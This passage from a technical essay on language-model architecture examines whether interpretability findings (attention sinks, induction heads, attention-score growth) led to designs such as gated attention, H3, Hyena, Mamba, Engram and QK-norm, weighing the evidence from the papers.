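Alibaba's Qwen team published far more evidence. In May 2025 Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, compared more than 30 ways of adding a gate to attention. In the best version, the model computes a set of numbers between 0 and 1 from the current token's vector $x_i$ and multiplies the output of each head by them:

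$$\text{output}'_i = \text{output}_i \otimes \sigma(x_i W_g)$$

Here $W_g$ is a learned matrix and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. A gate value near 0 suppresses that part of the head's output for this token.

"Gated Attention for Large Language Models" makes its main comparison using mixture-of-experts models with 15 billion parameters, trained on 400 billion tokens. The baseline reached a perplexity of 6.026 on held-out text, and the gated model reached 5.761. The gate added 201 million parameters, but adding the same number as extra query heads lowered perplexity only to 5.953, and adding 400 million as four extra experts lowered it only to 5.964. A much smaller gate, with one number for each head, added 1.6 million parameters and still reached 5.792, so the gain doesn't come from the size of the model.

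The results include only one figure for each design and no estimate of random variation, but some of the designs that didn't help give a rough idea of it. Gates on the keys and after the final output layer left perplexity at 6.016 and 6.017, within 0.01 of the baseline. A fall of 0.265 is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance.

The gate also nearly eliminated the sink. In the baseline, the first token received 46.7% of all attention on average, and 83% in one layer. With the gate, the average fell to 4.8%.

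Qiu and colleagues present this finding last, after describing the sweep of designs and attributing the winner's success to two properties of the gate. They write that the gate's many near-zero values led them to suspect that it might reduce the sink, so they measured attention on the first token to check. Their account implies that sink research played no part in the gate's invention, but papers don't always present work in the order it was done. The team could have known about sinks from the start and saved them for a strong ending, and the paper's title includes "Attention-Sink-Free".

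Other details in the paper support the literal reading. In the introduction and an appendix, Qiu and colleagues describe tests of Switch Heads, an earlier design in which a router picks among several experts inside attention and a sigmoid scales the output of the chosen ones. When they reduced the number of experts to one, the router had nothing to choose, yet perplexity still fell from 6.026 to 5.808. This was the best result of any Switch Heads version they tried, and it suggested that the improvement came from the sigmoid rather than the routing. An accidental finding like this is a plausible starting point for a study of gates, and a less flattering one than a theory would be.

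The breadth of the sweep also suggests a general search rather than an attempt to remove sinks. A team trying to remove sinks would have had little reason to put a gate after the final output layer, where it can't change one head without affecting the others. The strongest evidence against this is that the team knew the work of Bondarenko and colleagues, who had already used a gate to help heads do nothing. Qiu and colleagues call it the work most closely related to theirs but don't say when they read it. Only dated experiment records could show whether they looked at sinks before or after finding that the gate worked best.

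Researchers name Qwen3-Next as the released model that uses the gate. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (Kim, Shin and Park, 2026) cites Qwen's announcement of September 2025, four months after the gating paper. Qwen's Lin Junyang co-wrote the gating paper, so the people building the models knew its results. Qwen3, which Alibaba released before that paper, has no such gate.

### Why a bias is also a gate

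OpenAI's bias and Alibaba's gate look quite different on paper, but a line of algebra connects them. Write $S$ for the sum of $\exp(s_i)$ over the tokens that a head can see. With the bias, the head's output is

$$\sum_j \frac{\exp(s_j)}{\exp(b) + S}\, v_j \;=\; \frac{S}{\exp(b) + S} \sum_j \frac{\exp(s_j)}{S}\, v_j$$

The sum on the right is the output of ordinary attention. The fraction in front of it equals $\sigma(\log S - b)$, so the bias multiplies the head's whole output by a sigmoid gate. In the example with three scores of 0 and $b = 0$, $S$ is 3 and the gate is 3/4, which matches the sum of the three weights of 1/4. Wang notes that Fu and colleagues also described the bias as a hidden gate in 2026.

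The same algebra applies to an ordinary sink. If the first token's value is close to zero, the head's output is what it would have been without that token, multiplied by $\sigma(\log S' - s_1)$, where $S'$ leaves out the first token and $s_1$ is its score. A model with a sink has therefore already learned a form of gating with its existing attention mechanism. OpenAI's design provides a cleaner gate, and Alibaba's provides a more flexible one.

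Alibaba's gate is considerably more flexible than the one implicit in OpenAI's bias. It has its own learned matrix and can suppress some entries of a head's output while passing others. OpenAI's gate applies a single value to the whole head, and that value depends on how well the query matches the keys. It also opens as the text grows. With $b = 0$ and every score at 0, the gate is 0.75 for three tokens and 0.992 for 128, so in a long text the model can shrink the head's output only by lowering the scores or learning a larger $b$.

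### Does losing the sink make a model better?

The gate removes the sink and lowers perplexity, but the Qwen team's variants suggest that removing the sink isn't the main reason perplexity falls. Most of the improvement remains even when a variant leaves much of the sink in place. The last column of this table gives each variant's fall in perplexity as a share of the best gate's.

| Gate in the 15-billion-parameter model | Attention on first token | Perplexity | Share of best gain |
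|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 6.026 | 0% |
| Separate values for every entry of every head | 4.8% | 5.761 | 100% |
| One value per head | 7.3% | 5.792 | 88% |
| Same values for all heads | 30.1% | 5.801 | 85% |
| On the values instead of the output | 29.7% | 5.820 | 78% |
| Cannot go below 0.5 | 45.1% | 5.900 | 48% |
| Same values for all tokens | 36.4% | 5.917 | 41% |

A gate that can't go below 0.5 leaves the sink almost intact but still gives about half the improvement. Sharing the gate between heads leaves nearly two thirds of the sink and reduces the improvement by only 15%.

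Qiu and colleagues offer a different explanation for much of the benefit. In ordinary attention, the matrix that makes the values feeds directly into the matrix that produces the output, and two linear steps in a row can do no more than one. A gate between them adds a non-linear step, which lets the layer compute a wider range of functions. This would explain why a gate after the output matrix did nothing. Normalising each head's output also adds a non-linear step between the matrices, and it lowered perplexity to 5.847 without a gate. Another of their tests fits this explanation less well. They added a purely linear function of the current token to each head's output, which puts no non-linear step between the matrices, yet perplexity fell to 5.882, more than half the best gain.

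Sun and colleagues tested the gate independently on Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens. They measured the share of heads that rely on a sink, whereas the Qwen team reported average attention. That share was 46.0% without a gate, 4.5% with a separate gate for each entry and 6.4% with one for each head. It was 31.2% when all heads shared one gate value, and above 41% when the gate ignored the current token. The two groups closely agree that removing a sink requires a gate that responds to the current token and differs between heads. An ordinary sink has both properties, which is why a simpler gate can't replace it. Sun and colleagues conclude that a sink serves as a makeshift gate and that models stop using it when they have a real one.

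In Sun and colleagues' models, however, the gate hardly improved perplexity, which fell from 10.1 to 10.0 with a gate for every entry and stayed at 10.1 with a gate for every head. The Qwen team's larger fall of 4.4% comes from mixture-of-experts models. The team also trained ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters, narrowing the feed-forward layers to keep the size equal. With 28 layers, the gate lowered perplexity by 1.3% after 400 billion tokens and by 0.8% after 3.5 trillion. Sun and colleagues round to one decimal place, so their results are compatible with a gain of that size. It is unclear why the mixture-of-experts models gained more, but their 32 query heads share 4 sets of keys and values, and the Qwen team argues that such sharing makes the linear bottleneck worse.

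Wang suggests that studies disagree because gates do two jobs. A head may need to withdraw when nothing is relevant, which Wang calls abstention, and it may need to suppress unhelpful material in the values that it does read, which Wang calls noise filtering. The gpt-oss bias can only do the first. Wang trained models with 10 to 350 million parameters, three times each, and measured how much the bias lowered the loss, then how much a gate on the values added on top:

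| Parameters | Fall in loss from the bias | Further fall from the gate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.0185 | 0.0036 |
| 50 million | 0.0068 | 0.0065 |
| 124 million | 0.0052 | 0.0054 |
| 350 million | 0.0103 | 0.0089 |

If abstention matters most in small models and filtering catches up in larger ones, then researchers who work at different sizes will naturally credit different causes. But this trend is uncertain, because the benefit of the bias at 350 million parameters was 0.0013, 0.0271 and 0.0026 in the three runs, so the average depends almost entirely on one of them. Wang also didn't test the Qwen team's gate, which by his analysis can abstain but can't filter individual values. Yet the version of that gate that can't go below 0.5, and so can't make a head abstain, kept half the gain in the 15-billion-parameter models, so something besides abstention must contribute there.

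These are the closest thing to a public test of what OpenAI's bias contributes, and the contribution is small. A fall of 0.0052 in loss lowers perplexity by about half a percent. Wang still found that heads in gpt-oss-20b send 34% to 48% of their attention to the bias. In his own models, that share grew from 12% to 54% as the models got larger, while the benefit shrank over most of the size range, perhaps because larger models without the bias learn to imitate it with a sink.

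The 2026 studies also disagree about why sinks form. Softmax's rule that attention weights must add up to one can't be the whole cause. When Sun and colleagues computed the training loss only for tokens after the first thousand or so, the share of heads with a sink fell from 46% to 13%, though the model still used softmax and perplexity stayed at 10.1. They argue that sinks mainly help heads ignore distant text while predicting from a short context. They also found that better-trained models tended to have more sinks. Doubling the training tokens raised the share to 63% and improved perplexity, which doesn't fit well with the idea that sinks are a defect.

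Another dispute concerns massive activations, which are extreme values in a few entries of a few tokens' vectors. Sun and colleagues trace them to early feed-forward layers and argue that the model uses them to form sinks. Kim and colleagues draw on research that says the reverse, that sinks cause massive activations. Many later tokens attend to the first one, so their training signals add up at its value vector, and large activations may be the model's response. The gate shrinks each of those signals. In a model with 410 million parameters, the signal at the first token's value vector was 25 times the average elsewhere without the gate and 6 times with it. Both groups could be partly right, but sinks don't require massive activations. In Sun and colleagues' models, extra normalisation cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, but the share of heads with a sink stayed at about 45%.

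Kim and colleagues call the Qwen team's explanation "largely phenomenological", meaning that it describes what the gate does without deriving why. They show that the gate weakens patterns aligned with the sink more than other patterns. This explains how the sink disappears, but not why the model predicts better. When they tested how well each layer's vectors could predict the next token, the gated and ungated models performed about equally well.

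The best evidence that removing the sink has a practical benefit comes from long texts. Qiu and colleagues trained gated and ungated models to handle 32,000 tokens, and at that length the two scored almost the same on RULER, a set of long-text tasks. When they extended both models to 128,000 tokens by changing how they encode position, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ungated one 31.7. They suggest that a sink depends on finely adjusted attention scores, which the extension disrupts, and that a gate doesn't depend on them. They acknowledge that they have no rigorous explanation. The gate also changes more than the sink, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from removing the sink.

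### How strong is the evidence for each lab?

| | OpenAI's bias in gpt-oss | Alibaba's gate in Qwen3-Next |
|---|---|---|
| **Origin** | Fair: OpenAI cites both earlier ideas, and the formula extends Miller's | Fair: the paper points to a surprise in the Switch Heads tests |
| **Motive** | Weak: OpenAI states what the bias does but not what problem prompted it | Fair: the team says it wanted to separate the effect of gates from that of other components |
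| **Selection** | Very weak: the card's architecture section has no comparison | Good: the team ran large tests before the release, but the paper doesn't rank the benefits |
| **Effect** | Fair: heads use the bias heavily, and tests on small models show a slight gain | Strong for removing the sink, good for perplexity, weaker for the explanation |

OpenAI more likely than not got the idea, directly or indirectly, from the work it cites. Both sources were well known long before the release, and the formula differs from Miller's by one learned number. But OpenAI may have drawn more on Miller's argument than on discoveries about trained models. The argument follows from the definition of softmax, so someone could make it without examining a trained model. Research on real attention heads added evidence that the problem does occur in practice, and that models develop a workaround which breaks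 when the first tokens are removed.

Sink research probably had little to do with why Alibaba first tried the gate, but it could have influenced the decision to keep it. By May 2025 the team had measured lower perplexity, better results at extended context lengths and far steadier training with the gate. At a high learning rate, the ungated 48-layer model failed to train on a trillion tokens, while the gated one reached its best perplexity. Qiu and colleagues suggest that smaller activations explain the stability, though training at the high rate still failed when they only capped the activations. A lab could have adopted the gate for those results alone, without considering attention sinks.

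## Did the discovery of induction heads lead to new architectures?

The papers that introduced H3, Hyena and Mamba all credit research on induction heads. The researchers say outright that this work shaped what they built or tested, so the link is more explicit than in either of the attention-sink cases. The credit seems best deserved for one part of H3, a layer that shifts information forward by one token. Mamba's main idea has an older and equally plausible source in the gates of recurrent networks.

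### How an induction head completes a pattern

Suppose each word in the text "Ada Lovelace met Ada" is one token. A model that can continue the pattern will give "Lovelace" a high probability as the next token, even if the name never appeared in its training data. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) describes how two attention heads in different layers do this together.

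1. A previous-token head, in the earlier layer, copies information about each token into the position after it. The second position now holds "Lovelace, preceded by Ada".
2. The induction head, in the later layer, looks from the final "Ada" for positions that "Ada" preceded. It finds the second position and copies its token, which raises the probability of "Lovelace".

The rule works for any pair of tokens, so it is more general than a memorised table of common phrases. It normally needs two attention layers, because the key at the second position has to contain information about the first, and only an earlier attention layer can have put it there.

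Olsson and her colleagues at Anthropic linked these heads to in-context learning, which they measured by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than one layer, the difference in loss rose abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, while induction heads were forming. A difference of 0.4 means the probability of the correct token is typically $e^{0.4} \approx 1.5$ times as high at the later position. One-layer models developed no induction heads and little in-context learning.

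The timing alone didn't show that the heads caused the improvement, so the team changed the architecture to test it. In their "smeared key" models, each key is a mixture of the current token's key and the previous one's:

$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1}$$

Each head learns its own number $\alpha$. When $\sigma(\alpha)$ is close to 0, the key at "Lovelace" is almost the key of the "Ada" before it, so a query from the final "Ada" can match it without using an earlier layer. If induction heads are responsible for in-context learning, one-layer models with smeared keys should develop it. They did, and larger models developed it earlier in training than usual.

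The researchers had therefore used their understanding of the circuit to predict what a design change would do, although they meant the change as an experiment rather than an improvement for developers to adopt. The prediction was strongest for small models. For large ones, Olsson and colleagues had mainly correlational evidence, and they call their evidence for the general claim "preliminary and indirect".

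### The shift layer in H3

State-space models avoid the high cost of attention in long texts by carrying a summary of fixed size from one token to the next:

$$x_i = A\,x_{i-1} + B\,u_i, \qquad y_i = C\,x_i + D\,u_i$$

Here $u_i$ is the input at position $i$, $x_i$ is the summary, or state, and $y_i$ is the output. Training sets the four matrices, and in the early versions they stay the same for every token. The computation for a text of $N$ tokens then grows roughly with $N \log N$ instead of $N^2$. By late 2022 these models did well on audio but trailed transformers by several points of perplexity on text.

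Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, looked for the cause with two toy tasks. Citing Olsson and colleagues, they say that researchers had proposed such tasks "as a mechanistic basis for in-context learning in Transformers". In the induction-head task, a model must recall which token followed a special marker earlier in the sequence. In associative recall, it reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then "a", and must answer "2". Existing state-space models did poorly on both, and the team concluded that these models could not remember the token that came after a given event or compare tokens across the sequence.

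H3 adds both. Like attention, it computes queries $Q$, keys $K$ and values $V$, but it combines them using two state-space models and entry-by-entry multiplication:

$$Q \otimes \text{SSM}_{\text{diag}}\big(\text{SSM}_{\text{shift}}(K) \otimes V\big)$$

In the example, the shift delays the key of "a" by one step so that it lines up with the value of "2". Multiplying the two lets "2" into memory because "a" came just before it. The second state-space model, whose matrix $A$ is diagonal, keeps "2" there for the rest of the sequence. When "a" appears again, multiplying by the query retrieves the stored value.

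The shift therefore performs the same function as the previous-token head, and the multiplication by the query does the matching. Fu and colleagues draw the first parallel in an appendix, where they sketch how two attention layers could solve associative recall and note that the first would approximate a shift matrix. The shift can also reproduce the smeared key, because it can output any fixed mixture of the last few keys, and a smeared key is a mixture of the last two. But the team took the multiplications from linear attention, an earlier approximation to attention that needs less computation.

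The table gives accuracy on the toy tasks for small two-layer models, and perplexity on web text for 12-layer models with about 125 million parameters. S4D and Gated State Spaces (GSS) are earlier state-space designs.

| Design | Induction-head task | Associative recall | Perplexity on text |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| GSS | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
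| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |
| GSS with two attention layers | – | – | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | – | – | 19.6 |

H3 closed 3.0 of the 3.4 points between GSS and the transformer, as one would expect from the team's diagnosis. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey of the field, also credits H3 as the first model to close most of the gap. But the toy tasks are an imperfect guide to language modelling, since GSS did worse than S4D on both of them and better on real text.

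The last two rows matter more for later models. When each design has two attention layers, H3's lead over GSS shrinks from 3.0 points to 0.2. Attention layers can form induction heads themselves, so the parts of H3 that imitate those heads add little.

Perplexity also did not reveal a weakness in the version without attention. Fu and colleagues trained such a model on 400 billion tokens and tested it on ReCoRD, in which a model fills a gap in a sentence with a name from a passage. It scored 15.8%, compared with 55.0% for the version with two attention layers and 39.6% for GPT-Neo, a transformer of the same size. The design had solved recall over 20 tokens, but it seems to have struggled with a similar task in ordinary prose.

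### Hyena

Two months after H3, a group that included several of the same researchers released Hyena. Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023), in *Hyena Hierarchy*, describe their test tasks as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability" and cite Olsson and colleagues, among others. Hyena alternates two operations, a long convolution (a weighted sum over all earlier positions) and a multiplication by values computed from the input:

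$$z^{1} = v, \qquad z^{n+1}_t = x^{n}_t\,\big(h^{n} * z^{n}\big)_t$$

Here $v$ and each $x^n$ are computed from the text, $h^n$ is a learned filter and $*$ is convolution. H3 is the case with two rounds and filters made by state-space models. Hyena inherited this basic pattern from H3, including any influence from induction heads.

Research on induction heads influenced the choice of filter more directly. Hyena's developers compared several ways of producing filters by testing them on associative recall, with longer sequences and larger vocabularies than H3's developers had used. A small feed-forward network that computes the filter from the position did best, and Hyena uses one.

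On sequences of 131,000 tokens, Hyena recalled the right answer 97.2% of the time and H3 0.6%. But the task may no longer have been measuring a capacity for induction at such lengths. A two-layer transformer scored 26.7% at 64,000 tokens, although two attention layers are enough for an induction head, so it probably failed because the task had become hard to learn.

The results on real text were closer. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, Hyena and a transformer with 125 million parameters both reached a perplexity of 18.6. On the Pile, a large mixed dataset, after 15 billion tokens the 355-million-parameter Hyena reached 9.2 and the transformer 9.1. Hyena used 18% less computation in that comparison, but under 1% less at the smaller size.

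Poli and colleagues also report that designs that scored better on their toy tasks had lower perplexity on the Pile. If that holds generally, a lab could screen ideas with tests that take minutes. However, the H3 results for S4D and GSS are a reason for caution.

### Mamba

Gu and Dao (2023) write in *Mamba* that they built on "intuition based on important synthetic tasks such as selective copy and induction heads". In selective copying, a model must remember certain tokens scattered among filler. A state-space model with fixed matrices struggles with this because it treats every token alike.

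Mamba solves this by computing several of the parameters from the current token, which Gu and Dao call selection. In the simplest case the state is a single number $h$, and the model computes a step size $\Delta_t$ from token $x_t$:

$$h_t = e^{-\Delta_t}\,h_{t-1} + \big(1-e^{-\Delta_t}\big)\,x_t$$

With a step size of 0.01, the state keeps 99% of its old content and adds almost nothing from the new token, while a step size of 5 replaces more than 99% of the old content with the new token.

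On the toy tasks, adding selection to an otherwise unchanged model raised accuracy on selective copying from 18.3% to 97.0%, and Mamba solved the induction-head task on sequences of more than a million tokens. In language modelling, the 3-billion-parameter Mamba averaged about four points higher on common-sense questions than Pythia-3B, a transformer of similar size, and also beat Pythia-7B. Pythia followed an older training recipe, however, and Gu and Dao compared Mamba with a stronger recipe based on LLaMA only at sizes up to about a billion parameters.

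It is less clear that anyone needed induction heads to think of selection. Mamba computes the step size as $\Delta_t = \ln(1+e^{z_t})$, where $z_t$ is a linear function of the token. Then $e^{-\Delta_t} = 1/(1+e^{z_t}) = 1-\sigma(z_t)$, and the update becomes

$$h_t = \big(1-\sigma(z_t)\big)\,h_{t-1} + \sigma(z_t)\,x_t$$

This is the kind of gate that recurrent networks had used for decades. Gu and Dao say they chose this form of step size because of its connection to such gates. They name two gated recurrent designs, QRNN (2016) and SRU (2017), among the methods most closely related to theirs.

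The Mamba paper also mentions earlier attempts to let the step size vary in state-space models. The main obstacle had been speed. Fixed matrices allow a model to process a whole text at once as a convolution, and selection rules that out. Mamba made selection practical with an algorithm that computes the recurrence in parallel and keeps the large intermediate states in the processor's fastest memory. This was software engineering, and research on induction heads made no obvious contribution to it.

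### How much credit does interpretability deserve?

*Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, presented H3 as a real example of interpretability research helping capabilities, a worry its author had previously known only in theory. The author did not expect H3 or Hyena to bring advanced AI much closer, but because of them took the risks of publishing interpretability research more seriously.

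The two quotations in the post are weaker evidence than they appear. In the first, Fu and colleagues say that a construction was "inspired by" the work of Olsson and colleagues, but this comes from the appendix on how attention could solve associative recall and isn't about the H3 layer. In the second, Hyena's developers say that their work "would not have been possible without" research of this kind. That sentence isn't in the acknowledgements of the version of the Hyena paper dated 21 April 2023, so it may come from another version or an announcement. The main text of each paper supports the post's claim better than either quotation does.

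After Mamba appeared, Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, thought this line of work was the strongest case that interpretability had advanced capabilities. But he doubted that interpretability deserved a large share of the credit (its Shapley value), because researchers had studied toy tasks long before anyone described induction heads.

He is right about the tasks, since versions of all three existed before the transformer. In 2014 Alex Graves and colleagues tested their Neural Turing Machine, a network with an external memory, by showing it a list of items, then one item from the list, and asking for the next. This is essentially the induction-head task. For associative recall, Fu and colleagues cite a 2016 paper by Jimmy Ba and colleagues, which used pairs of letters and digits. Selective copying is a variation on a task that Gu and Dao trace to a 2016 paper by Martin Arjovsky and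 colleagues.

But the older papers used recall to test memory in general, and gave little reason to think that recall in particular explained why one language model had lower perplexity than another. Olsson and colleagues gave a reason when they argued that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, and H3's developers cite them for that. Their argument helps researchers choose which of dozens of toy tasks to use.

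The H3 team might have tried recall even without the discovery of induction heads. It was a natural guess, since the most obvious difference between attention and a state-space model is that attention can look back at any earlier token. I think the discovery's contribution was somewhere between a decisive clue and a good citation for a hunch, and nothing in the papers narrows it further.

### Do released models use these components?

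A commenter on the case study, apparently Chan himself, wrote that, as far as he knew, none of the advances researchers had credited to interpretability had contributed to state-of-the-art models. That was a fair summary in 2023 but is now out of date for open-weight models.

Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models mix attention with layers of Mamba-2, Mamba's direct successor. In Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, three out of every four layers replace attention with Gated DeltaNet, and Alibaba kept this mixture for Qwen3.5 in 2026. Songlin Yang and colleagues introduced Gated DeltaNet in 2024 as an improvement on Mamba-2. It stores associations between keys and values in a matrix $S$:

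$$S_t = \alpha_t\,S_{t-1}\big(I - \beta_t\,k_t k_t^{\top}\big) + \beta_t\,v_t k_t^{\top}$$

The term with a minus sign erases what the matrix held under the key $k_t$, and the last term writes the new value. If the key has length one and $\beta_t = 1$, then $S_t k_t = v_t$, so looking up the key returns the value just stored. The number $\alpha_t$, which the layer computes from the current token, controls how quickly older associations fade.

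The parts of this layer come from several earlier designs. The token-dependent fading comes from Mamba-2, which belongs to the line of work that credits induction heads. The rule for erasing and rewriting is a version of the delta rule, which Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff published in 1960. The layer also passes its queries, keys and values through a short convolution over the last few tokens, much as H3 did with its keys. Gu and Dao describe H3's shift as a standard local convolution, and Primer, an automated architecture search at Google, had found a similar convolution in 2021. A short convolution in a new model is therefore poor evidence that the design came from work on induction heads.

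The influence of induction heads is easier to trace through the toy tasks. H3's developers adopted an existing test, associative recall, because of induction heads. In late 2023 Simran Arora and colleagues, including researchers who had worked on H3 and Hyena, estimated that associative recall explained 82% of the perplexity gap between attention and models built from gates and convolutions. They proposed a harder version of the task with several questions per sequence. Moonshot AI, a large developer, used that version in 2025 to test Kimi Linear, which mixes attention with a refinement of Gated DeltaNet.

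The same problem with recall explains why these models keep some attention layers. A string of $N$ random tokens from a vocabulary of $V$ contains $N \log_2 V$ bits of information. Once that exceeds what a fixed-size state can hold, no state-space model can repeat the string perfectly. Attention layers can repeat it because they keep every token's key and value.

In a mixed model, then, attention can do much of the looking up, and the other layers are there largely because they take less compute. With prompts of 1,536 tokens, Fu and colleagues' 1.3-billion-parameter hybrid generated 1,240 tokens per second, compared with 520 for a transformer of the same size. The small difference between the H3 and GSS hybrids suggests that developers could have had most of this speedup without a layer designed around induction.

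It is unknown whether the strongest closed models use these components. Some leading open developers have chosen other designs. MiniMax's M2 uses full attention, and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash mixes windowed and compressed attention. MiniMax did cite induction heads, but to explain why its windowed version had failed rather than as the inspiration for a new design.

### Engram, a memory for common phrases

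DeepSeek designed V4.1-Flash mainly to lower serving costs, but says it added a module called Engram "to strengthen model capabilities". Engram has 196 billion parameters, alongside 552 billion in the rest of the language model. It uses the last few tokens to look up a stored vector in a very large table, and a gate controls how much of that vector is added to the model's own. Unlike an induction head, which retrieves something from earlier in the same text, Engram retrieves what training has stored about a phrase.

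Xin Cheng and colleagues introduced Engram in January 2026, and their paper draws on analysis of models' internals before and after presenting the design. Before presenting it, they cite research on how a transformer processes a name such as "Diana, Princess of Wales". At the last token, the earliest layers represent Wales the country, and the model needs several more layers to represent Diana. Cheng and colleagues argue that the network is using up layers to reconstruct something it could look up. This specific finding about a model's internal computations points fairly directly to a lookup table.

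The researchers had expected Engram, a memory module, to help mainly with factual knowledge. A 27-billion-parameter model with Engram gained 3.4 points on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, over a mixture-of-experts model with the same number of parameters and the same computation. But it gained more, 5.0 points, on BBH, a set of reasoning problems. After training, they used interpretability methods to investigate why. Their analysis suggested that Engram relieves the early layers of routine reconstruction, which leaves more of the network free for harder work.

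This explanation can't have prompted the design, because it came afterwards. The finding about names could have, but its place in the introduction doesn't prove that it did, for the reason Medawar gave. Tables indexed by short runs of words are far older than transformers, and Cheng and colleagues present Engram as a modern version of them. The team also had a practical motive, because a lookup table adds parameters with very little extra computation. The evidence that interpretability helped motivate the design is about as good for Engram as for H3, and in both cases it comes from the developers' own account of work that had already succeeded.

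## Does fixing an unstable training run count as using interpretability?

QK-norm rescales queries and keys to a standard size before an attention head compares them. DeepSeek, Alibaba and the Allen Institute for AI all use it to keep training stable. The Google researchers whom Alibaba credits for the technique had found enormous attention scores inside a failing model, so in one sense they arrived at the fix by examining the network's internals. But they didn't need to know what any attention head was doing, whereas H3's developers drew on an account of how induction heads retrieve a token. Whether QK-norm counts as using interpretability depends on how one defines the term.

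### How attention scores grow out of control

Suppose a head can see only two tokens. If their scores differ by 1, softmax gives them weights of 0.731 and 0.269. If the scores differ by 20, the weights are

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-20}} \approx 0.999999998 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{e^{-20}}{1+e^{-20}} \approx 0.000000002$$

The softmax is now saturated, so nearly all of the head's attention weight goes to one token. Training can hardly correct this, because the gradient that reaches the scores is proportional to $a(1-a)$, where $a$ is either weight. That product is 0.197 in the first case and about 95 million times smaller in the second.

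This can happen even when queries and keys grow only modestly, because the score multiplies one by the other. Making both 4.5 times as long turns a difference of 1 between two scores into a difference of about 20.

QK-norm removes length from the comparison. In the form most common today, the model divides each query and key by the root mean square of its $d$ entries, then multiplies by learned scales $\gamma_q$ and $\gamma_k$:

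$$\hat q = \gamma_q \otimes \frac{q}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_m q_m^2 + \epsilon}}, \qquad \hat k = \gamma_k \otimes \frac{k}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_m k_m^2 + \epsilon}}, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{\hat q \cdot \hat k}{\sqrt d}$$

The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. While the learned scales equal one, no score can exceed $\sqrt d$, which is 11.3 for a head with 128 entries. The scales can still grow during training, but growth in the query and key weight matrices no longer affects the scores.

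### From translation to a 22-billion-parameter vision model

QK-norm began as a way to improve translation between languages with little training data. In *Query-Key Normalization for Transformers*, Henry, Dachapally and colleagues (2020) were also worried about saturation, but because they conjectured that it kept heads from learning to spread their attention, not because it made training fail. They point out that scores of 760, 752 and 750 give the first token 99.96% of the weight, even though the three scores differ by less than 2%.

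Their version divides each query and key vector by its length, so the dot product becomes the cosine of the angle between them. Cosines range only from −1 to 1, so even with the largest possible gap between two tokens' scores, the less relevant token would get 12% of the weight. They therefore multiply the cosine by a learned number, which starts at about 12 for their data.

Translation scores rose with QK-norm for all five language pairs, by an average of 0.928 points on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. Galician, the language with the least data, gained 2.2 points, almost half of the total gain. The comparison wasn't controlled, because the team also replaced another of the baseline's normalisation methods with a more ordinary one. They plotted the attention patterns of four heads, which looked more spread out with QK-norm. They concede that this check was not systematic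 and that why the technique helps "requires further research". They planned to study what the heads learn by adapting methods from research on BERT. Their interest in what heads could learn was closer to interpretability than most of the later reasons for using QK-norm.

Three years later, Google researchers used QK-norm to keep training from diverging. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani et al., 2023) describes a transformer trained to classify images, with patches of the image as its tokens. At around 8 billion parameters, the loss fell normally at first but began to climb within 2,000 steps. The team found that attention scores had passed 50,000 and that heads were putting nearly all their weight on a single patch. Normalising the queries and keys stopped the divergence and let the team keep the learning rate at 0.001, whereas developers of earlier vision transformers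 had lowered it to 0.0004 for larger models.

Djolonga and colleagues credit a manuscript on training instabilities by Justin Gilmer, Andrea Schioppa and Jeremy Cohen, listed as "to appear", and don't cite the translation paper. Gilmer, who also co-wrote the vision paper, may have known the earlier work or thought of the same remedy independently. Without the manuscript, we can't tell what he had observed when he first tried it.

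### Reproducing the failure in small models

Deliberately making an 8-billion-parameter model fail in training is too expensive for most researchers. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) reproduced the same failure in much smaller language models by raising the learning rate. QK-norm also prevented the failure in these models, and allowed one with 1.2 billion parameters to train at an extremely high learning rate of 0.3.

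They also investigated the cause, and their measurements suggested that the scores grew because queries and keys got longer, not because they pointed in more similar directions. The scores still grew out of control when the team replaced softmax with a function that treats each score separately, so saturation was not the root cause. They suspect the multiplication of queries by keys, which makes the scores grow with the square of the weights.

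One experiment tested how much harm large scores do on their own by forcing the maximum score in a 10-million-parameter model to chosen values. The loss got worse at around 1,000. At 10,000, the model did worse than one with no attention or feed-forward layers, which can predict the next token only from the current one.

The team then used these scores to predict a failure. Every run whose maximum score had passed 10,000 had diverged. They fitted a curve to the scores of smaller models, which suggested that a model with 4.8 billion parameters would pass that level at a learning rate of 0.01. They trained one and it diverged, with a maximum score close to the predicted value.

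Developers of language models have adopted QK-norm for the same purpose. The OLMo 2 report cites the source of the technique and shows its effect in a figure, as Türkoğlu notes. For Qwen3, Alibaba gives only the aim, "to ensure stable training", and says in the same sentence that it removed the biases Qwen2 added to queries, keys and values. Those biases may have contributed to the problem. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) reports attention scores of about 4,800 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model from the generation before Qwen3, and attributes the highest scores to query and key biases in attention-sink heads. Alibaba may have noticed the same thing, but its sentence about Qwen3 doesn't mention attention scores.

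QK-norm's effect on accuracy seems modest, judging by the inconclusive gain that Zhao and colleagues measured.

### QK-Clip in Kimi K2

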